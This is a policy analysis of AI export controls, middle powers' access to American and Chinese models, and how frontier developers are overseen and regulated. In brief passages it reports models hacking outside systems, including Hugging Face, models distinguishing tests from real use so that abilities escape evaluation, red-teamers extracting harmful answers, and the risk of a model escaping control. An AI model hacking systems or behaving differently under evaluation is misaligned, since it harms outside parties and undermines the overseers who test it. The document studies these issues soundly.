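On 16 October two ministries published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. The terms, from PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), are roughly as follows:

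| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Banned | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents built for defence or critical infrastructure |
| Restricted | Models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities |
| Automatic or simplified licence | Open-source releases; Chinese companies' own data centres abroad |
| Exempt | Technology already public through open release or academic papers; foreign use through websites, apps and other online services |

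Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the size threshold, but it is already public. Its successor would need a licence. LongCat 2.0 is below the threshold and would be covered only if it counted as world-leading. The clause on abilities is presumably there because size alone would be a poor test, since a developer can often train a smaller model to do most of what a larger one does.

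Public comment closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. Within about a week, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish models and license them abroad. MiniMax's registration covers forthcoming models as well as recent ones, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). In the same article, a start-up founder welcomed the draft, saying that smaller companies had held back abroad because they had to guess what was allowed.

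Beijing therefore still favours open models, but it has begun to build a way to stop one. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) gives much the same interpretation of the draft. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop a model, because the authorities already watch the platforms where dissidents would have to reach people. A model that could break into Chinese computer systems seems a likelier trigger, though K3 was still well short of that ability in July.

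### The best model or the widest use?

Government policy favors wide use of AI. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims to have AI agents and similar tools in 70% of key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says developers are interested in goals other than raw capability because of both industry constraints and Beijing's policy.

The companies' leaders often want more than that. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025. Their products have started to match these ambitions. An expert quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) calls Kimi K3 an "ambitious, even risky attempt" to stop being the cheap alternative. According to The Decoder, K3 costs an average of $0.94 per task, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's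 GPT-5.6 Sol, so its developer must expect customers to choose it for quality.

The State Council's plans and the founders' aims suggest different answers to whether China is racing to AGI. The founders' aims matter because the founders decide what their companies train. But their compute limits what they can train, and a government that cared mainly about AGI would probably have let them buy every Nvidia chip they could get.

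### What each government can compel

The US and Chinese governments have both tried to keep strong models from foreigners. The US letter of June 2026 covered even foreigners who only typed questions into Anthropic's models, while the Chinese draft restricts moving the model itself and does not restrict online use. Chinese companies can therefore keep their foreign customers, and a model that stays on their servers can still be withdrawn later.

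| Aim | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a model from foreigners | Did so for 18 days in 2026, on disputed legal grounds | Can stop a release, and is writing licensing rules |
| Stop a foreign purchase | Can review and block purchases of American companies | Undid the purchase of a company that had already moved abroad |
| Keep engineers at home | Has little power to, and gains more by attracting foreigners | Requires leading private-sector specialists to ask permission |
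| Overcome a company's refusal | Blacklisted Anthropic, which sued and kept its limits | Would face little resistance from the courts |
| Get a better model built | Depends on companies and their investors | Depends on companies and their access to chips |

Beijing has the advantage in every row except the last. It can stop a sale, a trip or a release, but it can't order a breakthrough, as DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips showed. In principle, Beijing is well placed to impose a common rule on China's developers, since it could halt all of them at once and no judge would intervene. But it would need a reason to do so while American companies continued, and provinces that have invested in particular companies might help them evade the rule.

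### Arms of the state, or firms with their own aims?

The US government increasingly treats Chinese developers as arms of the state. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies it considers to be helping China's military, according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026). Beijing called the list discriminatory. The case for the US view is partly legal, since a Chinese company can't easily refuse an official request for its data or models. China's military also already uses some of these developers' products. Beijing defends the developers abroad as well. When Americans accused Moonshot of distilling their models to build K3, the Ministry of Commerce denied the copying while also arguing that companies in both countries do it, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

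But governments often defend private exporters, as Washington has done for its own technology companies for years. The companies' conduct is better evidence of whether they are arms of the state, and much of it displeased Beijing. They kept asking for Nvidia's chips when officials wanted them to buy Chinese ones, and they ran price wars that the government was campaigning against. Manus' founders moved to Singapore and sold the company to an American one. In September the Cyberspace Administration was reported to be investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over suspicions that they had passed users' prompts to Claude. An arm of the state would be very unlikely to send Chinese data to an American company to save on compute.

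Some of the evidence fits both the view that the state has strong control over private developers and the view that its control is limited. Travel limits show how much power the state has over private engineers, but they also suggest that it isn't sure the engineers share its aims. Local funding ties companies to officials, but those officials serve cities that compete with each other.

The leading developers appear to pursue their own aims under a government that can overrule them. An American agency deciding whether to put sensitive data on DeepSeek's servers should assume that Beijing could get it, whatever Liang wants. But an analyst who treats each new DeepSeek model as a step in Beijing's plan will probably be wrong, much as Chinese officers were about AlphaGo.

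Open releases can't settle the question yet, because the companies have wanted to publish and Beijing has been content to let them. The new licences may provide a better test if Moonshot or DeepSeek wants to publish a model that the ministry would rather keep in China.

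## Countries without a leading developer

Most governments have no domestic frontier developer to restrain or protect. Their hospitals, banks and ministries use models from American or Chinese companies, so a foreign government can cut off their access. Europeans had talked for years about a presidential "kill switch" for American technology. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that the idea stayed theoretical until 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

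### Who lost access in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few foreign organisations can have come to depend on it. Even so, the order disrupted work and plans in several countries:

- In Britain, dozens of hospitals and companies lost access overnight, some of them in the middle of vital research. This is the account of Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).
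- South Korean agencies and companies had only just joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting trusted organisations find flaws in their own systems with Mythos, as reported by Shin (2026), in *US export controls on Mythos*.
- The European Union had negotiated for weeks and received an offer of Mythos in early June. It lost the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

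Anthropic had never given European banks Mythos, so they had no access to lose. But security experts thought the model could still be used to greatly strengthen attacks on the banks' systems (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*).

Allies got no better treatment than rivals. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that the British government asked for an exemption and Washington answered "zero chance". American organisations were also the first to regain access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still working with the US government on access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners. A French and an American power company may face the same attackers, but for a while only the American one could hope to have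 the best tool for finding its own weak points.

### What allied governments did about it

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Some delegates spoke to the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about letting "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, use the blocked models. French President Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some regards, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). At the end of the summit, the leaders jointly promised to cooperate more closely on AI, but the G7 has no formal powers, as B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) points out.

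The allies regained access to Fable 5 with no guarantee of keeping it. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it chooses, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

France made the most concrete change. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced the civil service would get a tool based on models from Mistral, a Paris company. He also said the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French company to replace the American software firm Palantir. Palantir replied that its contract, renewed in late 2025, was still fully in effect. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed over-reliance on certain models. He had already proposed that "middle powers" such as Canada, Britain, Japan and South Korea share compute and use their companies' place in the supply chain as leverage.

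Other governments moved closer to Washington. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI hardware, while the US was still blocking their access to its best models. The EU also sent a delegation to discuss a regular technology dialogue. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

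### Four ways to get AI

A country without a frontier developer can fund one, host other countries' data centres, adopt a model that anyone can download, or offer developers something they need. Each of these choices leaves someone abroad with leverage over the country.

| Choice | Case | What the country gives | What it gets | Who can still cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support a national developer | France | Government contracts and some state investment | A model under French law | Washington, by restricting chips |
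| Host data centres | United Arab Emirates | Land, power and money for equal capacity in the US | Chips and a share of the compute | Washington, for chips and models |
| Adopt a Chinese open-weight model | Singapore | The cost of adapting it | A copy to keep and alter | Nobody, but Beijing or the developer could withhold the next version |
| Trade testing skill for access | United Kingdom | Expert testers | An early look at new models | The developer or Washington |

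### France and Mistral

Mistral was founded in 2023 and is mostly privately funded, with the French state's investment bank among its shareholders. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Just before the June order, Mistral was in talks with investors at a valuation of €20 billion ($23.2 billion).

That is a large sum for a European start-up and a small one for a frontier developer. A one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $41 billion, so the entire company would be worth a little over half of one:

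$23.2 billion ÷ $41 billion ≈ 57%

Mistral's first large data centre, announced in June 2025, was to hold 18,000 Nvidia chips and draw about 40 megawatts. The company used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips for Mistral Large 3, its flagship model of December 2025. A Chinese company could reportedly import up to 100,000 H200s in 2026.

France could spend more, but it would have to spend far more to catch up. Anthropic's compute commitments of roughly $800 billion equal about a quarter of France's annual GDP.

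Germany's experience is discouraging. Its best-known developer, Aleph Alpha, announced more than $500 million in funding in 2023. By June 2026 it was struggling, and Cohere had bought it in a deal the companies presented as a diplomatic alliance between Canada and Germany.

### The Emirates and their data centres

The United Arab Emirates, which has money, cheap energy and land, made a much larger deal. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would cost about $205 billion at American prices. OpenAI and several partners planned to use one gigawatt, starting with 200 megawatts in 2026.

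The terms favoured the United States. The UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home, and to tighten its rules against passing chips to others. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42, the leading Emirati AI company, and the rest for American companies operating there. The chips came slowly. In November 2025 the US government approved up to 35,000 for G42.

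Hosting the chips doesn't give a country control of the models that run on them. The June order covered Emiratis along with all other foreigners, and a data centre in Abu Dhabi would have made no difference, because Anthropic owned the models and had to obey American law. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that strategic partners should help set controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". If Washington did cut off American models, the Emirates could run open-weight ones on G42's share of the chips, an option most countries don't have.

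### Singapore and Qwen

China presents itself as the more dependable supplier of AI. While the G7 debated access to American models, China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation, and Beijing offered free AI to developing countries (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*).

Singapore's government launched a S$70 million programme in 2023 to develop language models for Southeast Asia, whose languages American developers had served badly. AI Singapore, which runs the programme, based earlier versions of its SEA-LION model on open models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen. A compressed form of that version can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Because Singapore is neither poor nor hostile to the United States, its choice of Qwen is better evidence of the appeal of Chinese models than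 of the effect of diplomacy.

Nobody could have switched that model off in June. It is also far weaker than Fable 5, though the difference depends on the task. The June order was prompted by a report in which Fable had found software flaws, and Anthropic found in tests that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same ones. But even the later Kimi K3 could not replace Mythos for the hardest cyber work.

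A country that adopts a Chinese model also has to check it for hidden faults and political bias. It depends on the developer for improvements, and Beijing's draft export controls could hold those back.

### Britain's testers

Britain offers expertise rather than money. Its AI Security Institute tests new models and tells developers what it finds. The institute was founded in November 2023, following a government taskforce that received an initial £100 million. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

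Developers who give the institute access get their safeguards tested in return. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the institute among the groups that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, said the team got harmful answers out of the model within a few hours. The country still lost access to Fable 5 three days after launch, along with everyone else.

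The institute can't compel a developer to share a model, so its access depends on developers' goodwill. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their new models from Britain until American officials had tested them. A senior US official began explaining the request with "they're American companies", according to a Politico report relayed by Kelly (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). In October, the administration reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

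Britain therefore needs the consent of two parties, and either can change its mind within weeks. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the voluntary American review process also puts the US government ahead of every other partner. Maintaining testing skill costs little compared with maintaining a national developer, and it gives British officials knowledge that few other governments have, but it doesn't entitle British hospitals to use the models.

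### Who has the bargaining power?

AI companies now deal with governments in ways that only other governments used to. Anthropic spent weeks negotiating with the EU over Mythos. OpenAI has a programme of agreements with countries that want its data centres. At Evian, the G7 leaders pitched their partnership idea in person to the heads of AI companies (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*). They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose own government had just made him withdraw the models that the other leaders wanted.

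Anthropic could offer Mythos to the EU, but it couldn't promise that the offer would last. This is the main difference between a company and a state in these negotiations.

Buyers have some power too, because American developers' valuations depend on worldwide adoption, as Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes. A buyer's power depends on its next-best option. For example, the best American model might be worth 100 to a country, a rival American model 90, a Chinese open-weight model 70 and a national developer's model 60.

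| Who cuts the country off? | What it falls back on | Its loss |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | The rival American model | 10 |
| The US government, from all American models | The Chinese model | 30 |
| The US government, and the country won't use Chinese models | The national model | 40 |
| The US government, and the country has no alternative | Nothing | 100 |

A buyer can bargain with Anthropic by threatening to switch to OpenAI, and the EU had something like this option in July, when it was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos. But competition between American companies doesn't protect a buyer from the US government, which can stop all of them from supplying it. Only a model from outside the United States reduces the loss in that case. The June order affected two models from one company, so for most users it was closer to the first row of the table than to the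 others.

The US government also wants foreign customers to adopt American technology instead of that of adversaries. Its American AI Exports Program promotes "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Trade officers, ambassadors and an interagency group on economic diplomacy help approved packages, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. The Commerce Department runs the programme and also issued the June order, so any ambassador who sells an American package now has to explain why the same department won't switch it off. The risk gives buyers a reason to ask for guarantees, and Chinese developers an argument against buying American.

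The Emirati agreement speeds up the race, because most of the chips go to American companies and the Emirates must finance a gigawatt in the United States for each one in Abu Dhabi. A national developer far behind the leader probably adds little pressure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's capability is known, the leader's caution depends on the team in second place, and Mistral isn't close to second.

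### Independence or a trailing model?

At its present size, Mistral gives France more of a fallback than independence. It trains its models on Nvidia chips, so the US government could slow it down by restricting exports, but couldn't easily disable models already running on French computers. French users still had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 throughout the June order, so the order didn't show that France needed Mistral.

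The case for a national developer depends on the risk of a broader cut-off, in which a country loses access to all American models. In the example above, the national model is then worth 60 to a country that refuses to use Chinese models, and nothing to one that is willing to use them. Many ministries do refuse, at least for sensitive work, so a national model has real value to them. Funding a developer also pays for engineers who know how to train and repair models, expertise that a country doesn't gain by downloading a model.

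A fallback model is good enough for drafting letters or summarising files, but much less useful for cyber defence, where a country needs to find its security flaws before an attacker with a better model does. Carney's coalition might narrow the gap by pooling compute, but its members would have to agree on whose company gets it. Until then, a sensible middle power would probably keep buying the best American models, store a tested open-weight model on its own computers, and support a national developer only to the extent needed for work it won't entrust to either superpower.

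## Overseeing private developers under different national rules

A country that buys American or Chinese models also has to trust that somebody has checked them. Whoever checks them needs access to the models and their makers, enough expertise to understand what they find, and the power to delay a release that looks dangerous. A government that runs its own project starts with all of these, at least in principle. General Groves could inspect anything at DuPont's plutonium works because the government owned them. Someone overseeing a private developer gets only what a law, a contract or the company's goodwill provides, and a foreign overseer usually gets less.

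### What companies keep to themselves

Outsiders can have different levels of access to a developer's model. They can question it as any customer would, or test a version with its safeguards switched off. A deeper inspection would include the model's parameters, the training records and interviews with staff. Some proposals would assign this inspection to an embedded evaluator, an outside specialist with employee-like access to the company.

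Developers treat most of that material as trade secrets. They rarely reveal their training data or methods in full, and they say little about unreleased models. They have good reasons, since a rival could copy the methods, and a thief who obtained the parameters would have the whole model. But secrecy can also hide warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outsider who tested only the released product would not have seen those warnings.

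Most of the expertise needed to examine AI models is inside the companies that build them. President Trump has used this to defend self-policing, saying it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people with the skills to do this. But the work is getting harder even for them because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues found, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

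The power to delay is the rarest of the three. The British institute doesn't have it, and American officials have used it on disputed legal grounds. The US government also keeps the rules for its voluntary pre-release reviews secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who warn that officials may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

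### The Accord

The main American attempt to oversee all the leading developers at once is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI). Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

The Accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

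1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** makes its own assessment of the controls.
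4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast a company may develop AI. Its text raises the possibility of legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the Accord "morally binding". A company that publicly promised an audit and skipped it might face a deception claim under consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission brings such cases, but Duball notes that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse.

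The original text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by the end of the year. They promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also said they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

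Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The outside audit could still add something, but its value depends on details the Accord leaves to the companies. Companies don't have to publish the results, and each hires its own auditor, which gives auditors who want to be hired again some reason to be lenient.

### How much could the Accord reduce the danger?

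Gan applies the model of three racing companies to the Accord. It leaves each company as much to gain from speed as before, so the only way it can help in the model is through more or better safety work. Gan therefore supposes that every company devotes a larger share of its compute to safety:

| Compute for safety | Compute for research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule on speed |
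|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The companies race faster as safety work increases, because a safer technology makes haste less costly to them. Gan's formulas imply that with 25% of compute on safety, the risk would fall to about 46% if research stayed at 50%. The faster race therefore gives back about a quarter of the improvement:

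(53.6 − 46) ÷ (75 − 46) ≈ 26%

The result is similar if audits make safety research more productive instead of increasing its share. If each month of safety work yields 25% more knowledge, the risk at the old speed falls from 75% to 63%. The companies then raise research to 61% of compute, which brings the risk back up to 66%.

These results could be too pessimistic about a large rise in safety work. Safety and research together take 100% of compute in the last row of the table, which leaves nothing for customers. Unlike Gan's companies, a real developer needs revenue from customers along the way, so some of the extra safety work would have to come out of research and slow it down. But the Accord doesn't require any company to raise its safety share, let alone multiply it by five.

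Gan's model also can't measure whether monitoring and audits work. If an auditor discovers that a company's controls miss an AI model's attempts to break into other systems, fixing the controls could prevent a disaster without using much compute. But if the auditor misses the problem, the audit may only make everyone more confident.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement on how to test models is easier to defend than one on prices or output. An agreement to slow development is harder to defend than one on testing, because customers would have to wait longer for better products.

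### Five sets of rules

Governments with binding rules mostly require developers to disclose information. California, New York and Illinois have laws for frontier developers, the European Union has the AI Act and a code of practice that explains how to comply, and China has registration and labelling rules. In the table, "operations" are the arithmetic steps used to train a model.

| Rules | Who is covered? | What must they disclose? | Who checks? | Penalty |
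|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | A safety framework and a report on each new model, to the public; serious incidents, to the state within 15 days | State officials; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | A safety framework, to the public; serious incidents, to the state within 72 hours | A state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
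| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California and New York | An independent auditor every year, from 2028 | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU; the strictest duties normally start at 10²⁵ operations | Technical and risk documents, to regulators; a summary of training data, to the public; serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, which can test models itself; the code also calls for outside evaluators in most cases | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
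| China's registration and labelling rules | AI services offered to the Chinese public | A safety assessment, to regulators; labels on AI-made content, to users | The Cyberspace Administration, before launch | Correction orders, suspension and fines under other laws |

The penalties differ enormously. At its annual revenue rate of $68 billion, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine would be about $2 billion:

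3% × $68 billion ≈ $2 billion

The American fines are too small to deter a determined company, though a published violation could drive away customers or help someone sue it. OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' hack of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the models acted autonomously.

Only the EU and China have a clear power to keep a model off the market. The EU can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and China can refuse to register one. These powers apply only within their own markets, so an American developer ordered to withdraw a model from the EU could still train its successor in Texas. The governments also have different priorities. American state laws concentrate on catastrophes, such as an attack that kills dozens of people, while Chinese regulators pay close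 attention to political content when registering models.

The American laws still protect trade secrets. Under SB 53, a developer may black out parts of the documents it publishes to protect its trade secrets or security, but it must explain why and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders can see that something is missing but can't tell whether it matters.

The state laws may not last. In December 2025, after Congress had failed to override them, Trump tried to restrain them by executive order (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation*, 2025). In March 2026, the White House proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws but preserve general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection (Ferraro, *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws*, 2026). Congress hasn't agreed on a replacement. In June,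 OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal oversight, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. One federal law would be simpler for companies, but if Congress overrode the state laws before agreeing on new duties, companies would face less oversight than they do now.

### Is there a race to the bottom?

No frontier developer is known to have moved abroad to escape safety rules. People who fear a race to the bottom expect companies to move to the country with the weakest rules, or governments to weaken their rules so that companies stay. Manus left China for Singapore, but to get around American investment restrictions. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to go.

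Moving abroad wouldn't help a developer much in avoiding the EU's rules, because they apply to any company that sells its model in the EU. A developer based in Dubai would still have to follow the AI Act or stop serving customers in Paris.

Companies have withheld products from places with stricter rules. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU nearly four months after the United States and Britain, following questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't offer its next models that could handle images in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Rules can therefore delay a country's access to a product. Both disputes were mainly about personal data, and neither company was responding to a foreign rival.

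In a recent case in the other direction, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, while its competitors were free to continue. Altman said the next day that the company was sometimes choosing not to train a model at all. One company's decision doesn't prove much, and OpenAI had just had a series of embarrassing security failures. But the decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always forces a developer to release whatever it has.

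Governments have softened their rules more visibly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, by up to 16 months, partly to help European companies compete. New York's legislature first passed a RAISE Act that would have banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of disaster, but the final version dropped the ban and followed California's law more closely. Lobbying probably influenced these changes more than any company's threat to leave.

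### Promises that depend on rivals

The best evidence for a race to the bottom is in the companies' own policies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, documents that explain how a developer will handle dangerous abilities. Several of the leading companies have made their promises depend on what competitors do:

- **OpenAI's** Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the decision and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.
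- **Google DeepMind's** framework of 2025 warns that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.
- **Meta's** framework of February 2025 asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, Meta's own may no longer meet that test.
- **Anthropic** dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards were inadequate in February 2026. The new policy commits it to a delay mainly when it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were pushing ahead.

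None of these policies singles out China. Google came closest in February 2025, when it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Its executives cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead. This is the clearest case of a developer weakening a commitment while citing foreign competition, although Google also stood to gain military contracts.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing to give it to them protects very few people, and the careful company loses customers. This holds only if the rival's model is equally capable. Kimi K3, for example, was too weak at cyber tasks to give the leading American companies a good reason to relax their cyber safeguards. The argument also fails when the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, because every additional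 model brings its own risk.

The clauses could spread one company's low standards to all the others. Suppose that four equally capable developers have safeguards of strength 10, 8, 7 and 3, and the first three promise only to stay slightly ahead of the weakest. All three could lower their safeguards to about 4. If the weakest developer is in China, no American or European regulator can raise its standard. No Chinese model is publicly known to have triggered any of these clauses so far.

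National rules could stop the fall by setting a minimum, but SB 53 only partly does this. It penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but the developer may weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Rules that spread

Strict rules in one market can also raise standards in others. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls one form of this the Brussels effect, in which companies follow the EU's rules everywhere because making separate products would cost more. AI fits this idea in one respect, since training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive. If a developer tests a model for the EU and fixes a serious fault, its customers in the United States and Japan get the repaired model too.

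OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The signatures are weaker evidence of the Brussels effect than they look, because the companies already published safety frameworks and the code drew on that practice. California then passed a law requiring a similar practice, and New York followed. So far the rules have spread mostly because lawmakers copied companies and one another.

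China's content rules reached foreign users through DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. It had one model for everyone, so people who downloaded R1 abroad found some of the restrictions still in place. The American company Perplexity retrained a copy to remove them. Labels and filters are much easier to vary by country than a model is, so a rule about them is less likely to spread.

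Companies can easily make voluntary pledges across borders because the pledges require so little of them. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles in December 2026. The ten principles for responsible development followed a meeting with King Charles III.

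A rule that slowed development would be much harder to spread this way. Suppose a market provides 20% of a developer's revenue. If selling there requires tests that cost 1% of revenue, the developer will pay for them, and its customers elsewhere will also benefit. But if the developer had to delay all its research by a year while its rivals continued, it could easily lose more than 20% of its revenue. It would do better to leave the market, unless the other large markets imposed the same delay.

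## Attempts at cooperation between developers in rival countries

A developer might accept a delay to its research if the delay also bound its rivals, even if it would leave a market rather than delay alone. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such an agreement is so hard.

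### What came of the early promises

Developers from the United States, China and other countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, which has since renamed itself Z.ai. Each company promised to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

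Most leading American companies published some form of safety framework. Zhipu missed the deadline for doing so and suffered no penalty. Each company also set its own limits and could change them, which allowed Anthropic, less than two years after the Seoul summit, to drop its promise to stop training.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, made similar commitments through a domestic industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and protect data, but they didn't repeat the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. Most leading Chinese laboratories still published no safety evaluations in 2025, so outsiders could see little change.

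Scientists got further, at least on paper. Chinese and Western researchers have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, two of the most respected computer scientists in Canada and China, agreed on several red lines. For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. But most of the group didn't run the companies that train the models.

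American companies cooperate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Members fund safety research and warn one another about vulnerabilities and threats. The forum has no Chinese members, and some members have used it to share information about distillation by Chinese companies. It therefore serves partly to defend against those companies, which a wider agreement would need to include.

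None of these efforts limited anyone's speed or let an outsider check what a company was doing.

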